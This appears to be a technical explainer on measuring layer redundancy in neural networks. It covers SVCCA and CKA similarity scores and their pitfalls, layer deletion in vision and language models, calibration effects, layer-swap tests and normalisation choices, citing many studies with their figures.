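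To make smaller models, Zhang, Caesar and colleagues replaced each deleted run of consecutive layers with a simple linear function fitted on at least 100 scenes. VGGT-Ω lost 18 of its 48 layers, and its average error in camera position rose only from 0.31 to 0.33 metres. The original VGGT lost 10 of its 48 layers, and its error rose from 0.90 to 1.12 metres. These figures don't show that the deleted layers did nothing, because the linear functions replaced part of what those layers computed.

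The early layers of the stack are the easiest to remove, whereas in VGG networks the early layers were the critical ones. The difference may arise because the stack comes after an image encoder, itself a full vision transformer, which was left unaltered. The encoder may already do the processing that makes a classifier's first layers so important. This explanation would need testing, and Zhang, Caesar and colleagues say the cause of the pattern is unclear. They suggest following the removable regions through training to see when they form.

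## What do similarities between layers show?

Testing layers by deleting them is slow because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with depth. It takes less computation to run the same inputs through a network once and compare the activations of its layers. If two layers respond to the inputs in much the same way, the parts of the network between them may be doing little. Viespoli and Nanni used this idea when they removed the parts of vision transformers whose output was most similar to their input. The reliability of this method depends on what the similarity score measures.

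### Comparing layers with SVCCA

A layer's activations form a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. The tables for two layers have rows for the same inputs but often have different numbers of columns, and the third neuron in one layer doesn't correspond to the third neuron in the other. A similarity score therefore has to compare whole tables. For convolutional layers, researchers often treat each position in each image as a separate row, so that the columns are channels.

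Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, introduced a score called singular vector canonical correlation analysis. It takes four steps:

1. Record the activations of both layers on the same inputs.
2. In each layer, find the directions along which the activations vary most, and keep just enough of them to account for 99% of the variation. The rest is mostly noise.
3. Find the weighted combination of the first layer's directions and the weighted combination of the second layer's that correlate most strongly. Then find the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on.
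4. Average the correlations.

With $m$ pairs and correlations $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_m$, the score is

$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \rho_i$$

For example, suppose one layer consists of the neurons P and Q from the exclusive-or network, which detect a bright left half and a bright right half, and the other consists of the neurons P + Q and Q − P. The layers have no neurons in common, but weighted combinations of the second layer's neurons reproduce P and Q exactly, so both correlations are 1 and the score is also 1.

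Raghu and colleagues tested how many directions a layer needs to stay accurate. They trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random weights and found the directions that matched best between them. Then they restricted a layer's output to the top few of these directions, without retraining. In a fully connected layer with 512 neurons, 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer. When they kept individual neurons instead, they needed far more than 25 to reach that accuracy, whether they chose random neurons or the most active ones.

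This resembles the ski-resort result, where 20 of 512 neurons were nearly sufficient, except that a direction can draw on every neuron in the layer. When Raghu and colleagues took the top 20 directions and kept only the 100 neurons that mattered most to them, the network was less accurate than with the 20 directions intact. If each direction had used five neurons or fewer, 100 neurons could have covered them all, so the average direction probably uses more than five, and it may use many more. The result shows that the layer's useful activity has few dimensions, but that activity could still be spread over hundreds of neurons.

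They also compared each layer during training with its final state. Layers near the input settled first and later layers followed, except at the very top. Freezing layers from the bottom up during training saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images. Layers that settle early can still be important, since the critical layers in the VGG networks that Zhang and colleagues tested were at the bottom.

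A further experiment compared the layers of a ResNet with its final scores for particular classes. The similarity rose at earlier layers for fire engines than for dog breeds. Someone studying how the network represents fire engines might therefore reasonably start at an earlier layer than someone studying how it represents huskies.

### Why CKA replaced it

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argues that methods of this family ignore too many differences between layers. Canonical correlation analysis, the third step of SVCCA, gives the same result after any reversible linear mixing of a layer's neurons. If a layer has at least as many independent neurons as there are inputs, some mixture of them can produce any list of values, so any two such layers match perfectly. The method also gives the same weight to a direction that accounts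 for half of a layer's variation as to one that accounts for a thousandth of it.

Their alternative is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two tables of activations, after subtracting each neuron's average from its column. The linear version of the score is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F}$$

The table $Y^{\top}X$ has one entry for each pair of neurons, one from each layer. Each entry is the product of the two neurons' activations, summed over all inputs. The norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. We get the same score if we measure how similar each layer's activations are for every pair of inputs, then compare these similarities between the two layers. CKA therefore tends to be high if both layers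 give dogs and wolves similar activations and trucks very different ones.

To compare the scores, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network from different random weights. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy. The most similar layer should be the one in the same position.

| Score | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
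| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| SVCCA, better of two versions | 15.1% |
| Canonical correlation, better of two versions | 10.6% |

SVCCA was barely better than guessing, which would be right about a tenth of the time with about ten layers to choose from. Linear CKA's advantage didn't extend to transformers, where all the scores matched layers better than chance and one version of canonical correlation did slightly better than linear CKA.

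CKA also helped identify a network that was too deep. Kornblith and colleagues repeated each layer of a convolutional network two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but repeating the layers four or eight times reduced it. In the deepest version, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, which suggested that they contributed little. To test this, Kornblith and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of each layer, and its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway up. One could therefore replace the upper half of the network with the simple classifier.

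### What a score near 1 can hide

CKA ignores changes of scale and rotations, which turn the axes of a layer's activations without changing the distances between inputs. The layer with P + Q and Q − P is a rotated and rescaled copy of the layer with P and Q, so the CKA between them is 1, even though P + Q counts the bright halves of the picture and Q − P compares them. If all four combinations of bright and dark are equally common, no neuron in one layer has a correlation stronger than 0.71 with any neuron in the other.

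The two layers are not interchangeable either. In the exclusive-or network, the next layer computes A = max(0, P − Q) and B = max(0, Q − P). If it received P + Q in place of P and Q − P in place of Q, A would be 2P and B would be 0, so the output would depend only on the left half of the picture.

Kornblith and colleagues wanted a similarity score that doesn't change when a layer's activations are rotated, because networks trained from different random weights may represent the same feature in different neurons. Their score, CKA, therefore can't test step 3 of the argument, that several neurons represent a concept but far fewer than all. A layer with one neuron per concept has a CKA of 1 with a rotated copy that spreads every concept over every neuron, because CKA compares how activations arrange the inputs, regardless of which neurons produce that arrangement.

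Networks can look much less similar when their neurons are compared directly. Kornblith and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which Wang and colleagues looked for sets of neurons in two networks that could reproduce each other's activations. In intermediate layers, they found only very small ones. An explanation based on a particular group of neurons may therefore not apply to a retrained network, even if CKA matches the two networks' layers almost perfectly.

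Large activations cause a different problem. Let $u$, $v$ and $w$ be three lists of centred activations, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, so that they are uncorrelated. One layer has two neurons with activations $100u$ and $v$, and another has $100u$ and $w$. Only the pair of large neurons contributes to the top of the formula, so

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{(100 \times 100)^2}{\sqrt{100^4 + 1}\,\sqrt{100^4 + 1}} = \frac{10^8}{10^8 + 1} \approx 0.99999999$$

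Without the large neuron $u$, the first layer has only $v$ and the second only $w$, and their CKA is 0. If $u$ follows the brightness of the picture and $v$ indicates whether it contains a cat, the CKA with $u$ included is almost perfect, although only the first layer carries information about cats. SVCCA also fails here, because $u$ accounts for over 99% of the variation and SVCCA discards the rest. Plain canonical correlation would give 0.5, which is more sensible.

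Someone can therefore change a CKA score almost at will without changing the network's output. Adding a neuron with activation $100u$ to both layers raises the score from 0 to nearly 1, and the new neuron has no effect on the output if its outgoing weights are all zero. Adding different large neurons to two identical layers lowers the score from 1 to nearly 0.

### One channel in a diffusion language model

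Something close to the outlier example occurs in LLaDA-8B, a language model that starts from text with masked words and fills them in over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu, 2026) compares it with Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary language model with a nearly identical design. The paper measures how similar two layers are by taking the cosine similarity between their activations for the same token and averaging over tokens.

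Many of LLaDA's early layers were almost identical by this measure, even when more than 15 layers apart. Much of the similarity came from a single channel, whose activation was up to five times as large as the next largest and stayed high at every position in the text. When this channel was excluded, the layers looked less alike, though still more alike than Llama's.

Conzelmann and colleagues compare the channel to a constant that the network has learned. If that is right, the choice of similarity score matters. CKA subtracts each neuron's average, so a neuron whose value is always 5 has no effect on it. The same neuron raises cosine similarity, which is computed without subtracting the average. CKA might therefore have given rather different results for LLaDA.

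The channel that made LLaDA's layers look redundant is essential to the model. On a small set of school mathematics problems, removing it lowered LLaDA's accuracy from 83% to 0%, and the model answered by repeating one word. Removing Llama's largest channel lowered its accuracy only from 83% to 79%.

Yet the similarity did help predict which layers could lose weights. Conzelmann and colleagues used the pruning method Wanda to delete half of each model's weights. They either deleted 58% of the weights in the first layer and gradually fewer in later layers, down to 42%, or did the reverse. LLaDA did 8.4% better when the early layers lost more, and Llama did 8.4% worse. Wanda tends to spare weights that receive large activations, so it would have protected the outlier channel. When 70% of the weights were deleted, the pattern reversed for LLaDA on question-answering tasks, perhaps because the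 pruning had begun to remove weights connected to that channel.

To test whether the training method was responsible, they trained two small models with 160 million weights that differed only in that one, the diffusion model, learned to fill in masked words. The first four layers of the diffusion model had an average similarity of 0.877 and the last four 0.787, compared with 0.818 and 0.829 in the ordinary model. The diffusion model was also harmed less when its early layers lost more weights. It had no outlier channel, so neither result depended on one. But this is one pair of models, and LLaDA is the only large diffusion model they examined that did not begin as an ordinary model. DREAM-7B, which began as one, had nearly the same similarities as the model it came from.

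### Blocks of similar layers

Wide and deep image networks often contain long blocks of consecutive layers with very similar activations. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, found these blocks in networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet when the width or depth was large relative to the amount of training data. The layers within a block shared a dominant first principal component, the direction along which their activations varied most. The blocks differed between trained networks, although the networks had other learned features in common.

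Nguyen and Raghu (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the blocks to a small group of pictures with similar simple statistics. These pictures dominated the geometry of every layer in the block, and different random starting weights could lead to different dominant pictures. The block appeared early in training, but its underlying activations and dominant pictures kept changing substantially.

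A few pictures can matter this much because CKA works with squared activations. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 100 on ten pictures and either 1 or −1 on the other 9,990. The ten pictures contribute 100,000 to the sum of squares and the rest contribute 9,990, so a thousandth of the pictures account for about 91% of the variation. Two layers could respond similarly to those ten pictures and differently to all the others and still get a high score. One should at least repeat the comparison without the dominant pictures before concluding that a block of layers is idle.

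Residual connections are another source of similarity. Kornblith and colleagues found that activations in a ResNet resembled one another when recorded after each block's addition, but not when recorded inside the blocks, so the measured similarity depends on where one records. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) found that lower and higher layers were much more alike in vision transformers than in ResNets. When they trained a transformer without the residual connections in one block, the layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it. Accuracy fell by 4% when the block was in the middle of the network. Much of the similarity evidently came from information that bypassed the layers, so it is a poor measure of how useful the layers' own contributions were.

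### Does pruning change a layer?

*On the Similarity between Hidden Layers* (Ansuini, Medvet and colleagues, 2020) used SVCCA to measure how similar a network's layers stayed to their original versions after lottery-ticket pruning. If pruning deletes only what a network doesn't need, the layers might be expected to stay much the same. The networks classified CIFAR-10 images from two, four, six, eight or all ten classes. In the three harder tasks, with six or more classes, the first layer and the fully connected layer stayed similar to their unpruned versions, while the middle layers changed most. In the two easier tasks, similarity fell with depth. Ansuini and colleagues suggested that the fully connected layer brings different intermediate activations back to a common result.

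That explanation looked weaker after the same researchers tried other similarity scores. In *Investigating Similarity Metrics for Convolutional Neural Networks*, they pruned three networks in rounds, retraining after each one, until about 1.5% of the weights remained. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, SVCCA and CKA gave very different results.

| VGG-16, pruned and unpruned | SVCCA | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest similarity in any layer | just above 0.3 | at least 0.75 |
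| Pattern from input to output | falls, then recovers | declines slowly |
| Output layer | above 0.9 | about 0.77 to 0.95 |

SVCCA showed large changes in the middle layers and almost none in the output. CKA showed no large changes in any layer, and the output was among the less similar layers. In the ResNet, CKA stayed around 0.9 or higher, while SVCCA fell below 0.5.

This is probably because SVCCA gives equal weight to every direction it keeps, while CKA gives more weight to directions with more variation. Pruning may have preserved the few largest directions and altered many smaller ones. Kornblith and colleagues saw a similar pattern in unpruned networks trained from different random weights, which shared mainly their largest directions. Neither score shows whether the smaller directions matter. The pruned VGG-16 was about as accurate as the original, so its accuracy didn't depend on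 the original versions of those directions, but it had also been retrained many times.

### How reliable is CKA?

CKA can be high by chance if there are too few inputs. For two layers of $p$ neurons with completely unrelated random activations on $n$ inputs, it averages roughly

$$\frac{p}{p + n}$$

With 1,000 neurons and 100 pictures, this value is 0.91, and with 10,000 pictures it is 0.09. Statisticians have corrections for this kind of bias, and *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) covers applying them to both brains and artificial networks. Using more data also helps. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA gave stable results with 10,000 ImageNet pictures, but a version that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000.

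A similarity score can measure the wrong thing no matter how much data is used to compute it. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) reports that CKA and a weighted version of canonical correlation each failed an intuitive test. It proposes judging scores by how well they track differences in function, such as differences in how accurately a simple classifier can perform a language task from a layer's activations. CKA did better than the weighted score on both language tasks of this kind, so CKA's failure on the intuitive test is not a reason to return to the older methods.

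Model stitching measures function more directly. It connects the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another through a small trained layer, and tests whether the combination works. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that CKA values are harder to interpret than stitching results because the numbers have no intuitive meaning. For example, a CKA of 0.9 does not mean that two layers are 90% the same. The paper also found that one variant of CKA could differ considerably from the corresponding stitching result. A weakness of stitching is that the trained layer may correct differences that would otherwise matter.

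### From similar layers to dispensable ones

A layer can be essential even if its output is almost the same as its input. Suppose a layer receives two neurons with values $100u$ and $w$ and outputs two with values $100u$ and $v$, where $v$ is the information about cats, and the next layer uses only the second neuron. CKA between the layer's input and output is almost exactly 1, but the network can't recognise cats without the layer. Conversely, if a layer adds a large neuron that no later layer uses, its output will be very different from its input, but deleting the layer will do no harm.

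Small changes between layers can also add up. Suppose nine successive layers have one neuron each, and each neuron has a correlation of 0.98 with the next. For single neurons, CKA is the square of the correlation, so neighbouring layers score 0.96. A correlation of 0.98 corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees. If all eight steps turn the activations the same way, the first and ninth layers are about 90 degrees apart and their CKA is close to 0. Each layer looks redundant when compared with its neighbour, even though the eight steps together replace almost all of the signal. This is one possible reason a deep ResNet can lose any single block with little harm and still need the blocks as a group.

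Conzelmann and colleagues add that high similarity between layers can have two very different causes. A layer may have learned so little that it passes its input on nearly unchanged, or it may have learned a few very strong directions that dominate the rest. Deleting the first kind of layer should be fairly safe, but damaging the strong directions in the second kind can ruin the model, as happened with LLaDA.

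Similarity is still useful for deciding what to test. Deleting every run of consecutive layers from a large model, as Zhang, Caesar and colleagues did with VGGT, is impractical for most researchers. They could instead use similarity to pick perhaps 20 runs, delete those without retraining, and measure the behaviour they want to explain. The sample should include a few runs with low similarity, to test whether the network can do without some of those layers too.

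## Which layers matter in language models?

Like ResNets, language models have residual connections, so their layers are easy to delete. Researchers have tried this on many models. Some report that the deep layers contribute little, while others find that the damage from deleting a layer grows with its depth.

### Two scores for a layer

The more direct of the two usual scores is the rise in perplexity when layer $i$ is missing:

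$$\Delta\text{PPL}_i = \text{PPL}_{\text{without layer } i} - \text{PPL}_{\text{full model}}$$

Computing it takes a separate run of the model for every layer. Block Influence takes only one run of the intact model. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, write it as

$$\text{BI}_i = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x_i \cdot x_{i+1}}{\lVert x_i \rVert\,\lVert x_{i+1} \rVert}\right]$$

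where $x_i$ is a token's list of activations on entering layer $i$, $x_{i+1}$ is the list on leaving it, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over tokens and texts. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists, so a layer that never changes their direction scores 0.

A layer with low Block Influence can still be essential to a later layer. Suppose a token enters a layer with activations (10, 0) and the layer adds (0, 1). The output is (10, 1), so the cosine similarity is 100 / (10 × √101) ≈ 0.995 and the Block Influence is about 0.005. If a later layer reads only the second coordinate, it receives 1 with this layer and 0 without it, so it depends entirely on this layer. CKA can also understate a layer's importance in this way.

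Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Write Back the Δ* that small changes between neighbouring layers added up over longer distances in Gemma3-1B.

Perplexity can also understate a layer's importance because it averages over every token in a text, and many tokens are easy to guess from grammar and the few words before them. A layer that the model needs only for arithmetic might hardly affect the average.

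### Deleting the deep layers

Men and colleagues introduced the Block Influence score with ShortGPT, a pruning method that deletes the lowest-scoring layers. Gromov and colleagues instead deleted the block of consecutive layers whose output was closest in angle to its input, then trained a small set of added weights to repair the model. According to *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (Usama and Jung, 2026), Men and colleagues could remove middle layers with minimal loss of performance, and Gromov and colleagues found that up to half of the layers in some models were dispensable after retraining.

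How well a pruned model performs depends heavily on the test. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) applied ShortGPT's rule to newer models and replaced the missing layers with a linear function. After Llama-3.1-8B lost 8 of its 32 layers, its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 13.7 to 39.4, and its average accuracy on five tests of common sense and school science fell from 72.4% to 59.5%. Qwen3-14B did worse after losing 10 of its 40 layers. Its perplexity rose from 15.0 to 48.2, and its accuracy fell from 73.0% to 49.2%. Yet the two pruned models scored 67.1% and 68.4% respectively on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, on which guessing would score 25%.

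Deleting layers does more harm on tasks that require a long written solution. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) describes deleting single layers from three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Some deletions sharply lowered scores on school mathematics and programming, while scores on summarising news articles stayed largely stable. A small general loss of quality could explain this even if no layers specialise in reasoning, because errors accumulate over many steps. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it solves 82% of the problems. At 95% per step, it solves only 36%.

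Pruning layers by their individual scores can also remove too many from the same region. Usama and Jung halved the depth of thirteen models by grouping similar layers and keeping one from each group. After the same retraining, twelve of the thirteen had lower perplexity than the versions pruned with ShortGPT. They also argue that similar layers are often far apart. In Qwen2.5-7B, 125 pairs of non-adjacent layers had a CKA similarity of at least 0.8, compared with only 26 adjacent pairs. But the model's 28 layers form 351 non-adjacent pairs and only 27 adjacent ones, so similarity is still much more common between neighbours (96% of adjacent pairs, compared with 36% of non-adjacent pairs).

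### Two models with 80 layers

Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about depth. They deleted one layer at a time from the 80-layer models Qwen2.5-72B and LLaMA-3.3-70B and measured perplexity on web text. Deleting one of the first few layers raised perplexity above 10,000. After those, the damage grew with depth, so Chen and Wei consider the shallower layers more redundant and the deeper ones increasingly important.

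The conflict could come from the choice of models, the measure, the retraining or the number of layers deleted. The measure probably explains most of it, because Su and colleagues produced both patterns in the same models with the same repair. When they searched for deletions that kept perplexity on Wikipedia text low, they removed middle layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, and MMLU scores fell to between 24% and 28%. When they searched with MMLU questions instead, they removed deep layers. Qwen3-14B then scored 53.3% after losing 15 of its 40 layers, while no other method they tried scored above 26.7%. Deep layers can evidently matter much more for predicting text than for answering multiple-choice questions.

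The layers that matter also differ between models. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) reports that in LLaMA-2-7B, removing any one of 21 of the 31 layers tested raised perplexity by less than 0.5, and that removing layer 12 raised it least. In Mistral, the layers whose removal raised perplexity least were deep ones, 23 to 27. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) found that deleting a single layer from Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by 73.9% for layer 6, 2.5% for layer 17 and 11.2% for layer 32. The steady increase with depth in the two 80-layer models is therefore not a general rule. Testing those two models on MMLU after each deletion would show whether the measure explains their results too.

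Retraining can hide large differences between layers, though it isn't needed to explain the conflict. Lei, He and colleagues (2025), in *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers*, studied models that turn texts into lists of numbers for a search engine. Deleting 16 attention layers from a finished search model lowered its average score from 59.1 to 2.7, and deleting 16 MLP layers lowered it to 24.7. When they instead deleted the same number of layers from an ordinary language model and then trained it for search, it scored 53.7 without the attention layers and 55.3 without the MLP layers, compared with 56.1 for the full model.

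Lei and colleagues also note that studies of text generation usually find attention layers easier to remove, the reverse of their own result. A search model may need more of its attention layers because it has to combine a whole text into a single vector.

### Deleting one layer or many

The damage from deleting single layers may not predict the damage from deleting several together, as the experiments on vision networks showed. Su and colleagues studied this unusually thoroughly, testing about 53,000 pruned models from four families. A 32-layer model can lose eight layers in about 10.5 million ways, so they treated each pair of neighbouring layers as one group and tested every combination of up to six groups (four in the largest model).

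If $c(S)$ is the rise in the model's loss (the logarithm of perplexity) after deleting the set $S$, the interaction between groups $i$ and $j$ is

$$\mu_{ij} = c(\{i,j\}) - c(\{i\}) - c(\{j\})$$

A positive interaction means that deleting two groups together does more damage than the sum of the damage from deleting each alone. In each model, three to five groups were critical, meaning that deleting one of them more than doubled perplexity. These were usually the first groups, as in Chen and Wei's models. Among the other groups, the interaction was positive for close neighbours and almost disappeared for groups more than about ten layers apart.

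Without any repair, spreading the deletions out therefore worked better. When four or more groups were deleted, deleting the best single block gave a perplexity 18% to 588% higher than deleting the best combination. Choosing the groups with the smallest individual effects also did badly, because these tended to be close together. In Gemma-3-4B, deleting four groups chosen this way gave a perplexity 581% above the lowest possible.

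The linear repair nearly reversed this result. One linear function can replace a whole run of missing layers, including their joint effect, so the best choice became a single block or a block plus one other run. The table shows perplexity for the largest number of groups tested in each model.

| Model | Groups deleted | Full model | Best choice without repair | That choice, repaired | Best choice with repair |
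|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6 of 14 | 26.5 | 229.2 | 80.2 | 76.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6 of 17 | 32.0 | 93.5 | 64.1 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 of 16 | 13.7 | 84.2 | 44.1 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 of 20 | 15.0 | 23.1 | 25.6 | 19.1 |

The least important set of layers depended on what replaced it, even when the weights, the text and the measure were fixed. Su and colleagues tried only one kind of repair, so a different set of layers might be least important with other kinds.

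Deleting parts together can also do less damage than deleting each one separately would suggest. *Accordion* (2026) describes a model that runs its layers a second time. Cancelling the second pass of one layer at a time raised the loss by a total of 53.30 thousandths of a unit per token across the layers, but cancelling all the second passes together raised it by 13.38. Adding up the single-layer results would therefore exaggerate the value of the second pass.

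### Calibration decides which layers look redundant

Choosing which layers to delete requires a calibration, which consists of some text and a measure to optimise on it. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, tested how much the calibration matters compared with the search method. They deleted 7 or 9 layers from LLaMA3-8B, LLaMA3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B without retraining, using seven search methods and two calibrations. One calibration minimised perplexity on web text. The other maximised a likelihood margin on commonsense questions, which measures how much more probability the model gives the right answer than the alternatives.

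The perplexity calibration mostly selected consecutive layers from the middle and later parts of the models, while the question calibration selected layers spread over more of the depth. The table gives results for the simplest search, which deletes the layers with the smallest individual effects. Perplexity is averaged over three collections of text, and accuracy over six question-answering tests.

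| Model | Layers deleted | Perplexity, web-text calibration | Perplexity, question calibration | Accuracy, web-text calibration | Accuracy, question calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 0 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 75.9% | 75.9% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 7 | 21.0 | 166 | 59.3% | 62.5% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 9 | 28.2 | 1,006 | 56.0% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 25.4 | 7,165 | 58.9% | 55.4% |
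| Qwen3-8B | 9 | 32.4 | 54,071 | 54.7% | 53.3% |

The model with a perplexity of 54,071 is useless for writing text, but it answered 53.3% of the questions correctly, when guessing would score about 38%. It did nearly as well as the model with a perplexity of 32.4. OLMo-7B also kept some of its multiple-choice accuracy after losing its super weights. These results are a good reason to distrust claims of redundancy that rest on multiple-choice tests alone.

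The results are stronger evidence that redundancy depends on the calibration than that calibration matters more than search. Calibration had a much larger effect than the search method on perplexity, but not on accuracy. Changing the calibration shifted average accuracy by at most 5.8 points, while changing the search method shifted it by up to 7.5. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry.

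They also say the search methods converged on similar layers, but this was only partly true. They measured agreement between two methods by dividing the number of layers both selected by the number at least one selected. With the perplexity calibration, this ratio averaged 0.63 for the LLaMA models and only 0.36 for Qwen3-8B.

The two calibrations used different text and different measures, so the experiment can't separate the effects of text and measure. Minimising perplexity on the commonsense questions would have helped distinguish them. Kim and colleagues also used one random seed throughout, so small differences in accuracy may not be reliable.

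### Two ways to swap layers

Garcia argues that even the statement "these two layers are equivalent" is incomplete without a test protocol. A replacement test copies the weights of layer $j$ into layer $i$, so one layer's computation runs twice and the other's disappears. An interchange test swaps the two layers, so each still runs once but at the other's depth. Garcia scores both by how much they change the model's predictions for the next token:

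$$d_{\text{interchange}}(i,j) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{i \leftrightarrow j}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $p$ gives the original model's probabilities after the text $x$, and $p_{i \leftrightarrow j}$ gives those after the swap. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical. The replacement score applies the same formula to copying in each direction and takes the larger result.

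The two tests can easily give different results. Suppose one layer always adds (1, 0) to a token's activations and the next always adds (0, 1). Interchanging them makes no difference, since the total is (1, 1) either way, but replacing the second layer with a copy of the first gives (2, 0). A low interchange score means that the order of the layers hardly matters, not that either can be removed. Garcia argues for using the score in pruning because, if order hardly matters, each layer's contribution barely depends on the other's output, so deleting one should leave the other working normally. But the deleted layer's contribution is still lost.

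Garcia used both scores to choose layers for deletion, then measured perplexity on the same Wikipedia text for every method. The table also includes Block Influence and a search that repeatedly tests deletions and removes the layer whose deletion does the least harm.

| How layers were chosen | Qwen3-8B, rise in perplexity after deleting 1 / 3 / 5 layers | Llama-3.1-8B, rise in perplexity after deleting 1 / 3 / 5 layers |
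|---|---|---|
| Interchange | 2.5% / 10.2% / 45.4% | 9.2% / 40.3% / 85.0% |
| Replacement | 11.2% / 48.1% / 116.5% | 9.2% / 39.1% / 84.7% |
| Repeated deletion tests | 2.5% / 11.2% / 46.2% | 9.2% / 28.3% / 57.2% |
| Block Influence | 2.5% / 20.3% / 259.8% | 24.1% / 489.5% / 764.7% |

On Qwen3-8B, the choice of swap test made a large difference. Replacement favoured deleting late layers such as 28, 31 and 32, while interchange favoured layers between 15 and 21. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests chose different layers but did about equally well. However, deleting three random layers raised perplexity by 40.4%, almost exactly as much as deleting the three chosen by interchange. Both tests beat random choice when five layers were deleted.

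Garcia also compared the tests in two small Pythia models at different stages of training. The gap between replacement and interchange scores grew as training progressed, so the network's design alone doesn't determine it.

The poor results for Block Influence need more caution. Garcia calls the failure structural and says that the method selects early layers that later predictions depend on. In Llama-3.1-8B, it selected layers 2, 3 and 5. But when Su and colleagues applied ShortGPT's rule to the instruction-tuned version of that model, it selected deep layers, and *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* reports that Block Influence selected layers 21 to 29 in LLaMA-2-7B. Garcia's poor results may therefore be partly due to how the score was computed. They also varied between runs. In a second run on Qwen3-8B, deleting five layers by Block Influence raised perplexity by 137.7%,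 compared with 259.8% in the first.

### Does normalisation make deep layers idle?

Language models repeatedly normalise their activations, which means rescaling them to a standard size. Most use Pre-LN, in which each attention part or MLP, written $F$, reads a normalised copy of the running total $x$ and adds its output to the original:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F(\text{LN}(x_l))$$

The running total tends to grow, so each new contribution is smaller relative to it. Suppose every contribution has length 1 and is at right angles to the total so far. After 4 additions, the total has length 2 and the next contribution has a Block Influence of 0.106. After 64 additions, the total has length 8 and the next contribution has a Block Influence of 0.008. Usama and Jung describe work by Sun and colleagues that attributes the redundancy of deep layers to this kind of growth, which makes the layers act more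 and more like ones that pass on their input unchanged.

The shrinking score doesn't necessarily mean that late contributions matter less to the final answer. In the example, the 5th and 64th contributions have the same length in the final total because nothing rescales the earlier one separately, although the 5th has more influence on the layers in between. This could partly explain why deep layers can have a low Block Influence and still matter for perplexity, as they did in the 80-layer models.

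The older arrangement, Post-LN, normalises the total after each addition, so the total can't keep growing. Its drawback is that the training signal shrinks by a factor of about √2 at each step back through the network. Over 64 steps it falls to about one four-billionth of its original strength. Chen and Wei propose a variant called KEEL:

$$x_{l+1} = \text{LN}\big(\alpha\,x_l + F(\text{LN}(x_l))\big)$$

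KEEL sets $\alpha$ to the number of attention parts and MLPs in the network. With 64 of them, about 99% of the training signal survives passing through the residual connections. But if each contribution starts at a similar size to the unscaled total it joins, multiplying that total by $\alpha$ makes the contribution only about 1/64 as large as the total. KEEL's advantage is therefore unlikely to come simply from larger individual contributions.

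Chen and Wei trained a Pre-LN model and a KEEL model on the same 250 billion tokens, then deleted single layers from each. Deleting shallow layers did more damage in KEEL, which they interpret as greater effective depth, meaning that more of its layers are useful. In both models, the damage still grew with depth after the first layer. These results do not fit well with the usual explanation of idle deep layers, because the two models differed most clearly in their shallow layers.

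In models with 3 billion weights and 512 parts, counting both attention parts and MLPs, KEEL raised the average score over 14 tests by 1.0 to 3.3 points compared with Pre-LN at the same learning rate. The Pre-LN model with 512 parts scored 52.3 and a wider one with 128 parts scored 52.2, so the extra depth added almost nothing on average. KEEL scored 55.5 with 512 parts.

Sok and colleagues offer another explanation for idle deep layers, based on attention. Each attention head, one of several parallel units within an attention part, must distribute a total weight of 1 over the tokens available to it. A head with nothing useful to retrieve can place most of that weight on the marker that begins the text. In Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, such heads were concentrated in deep layers, and deleting any one of them hardly changed MMLU accuracy.

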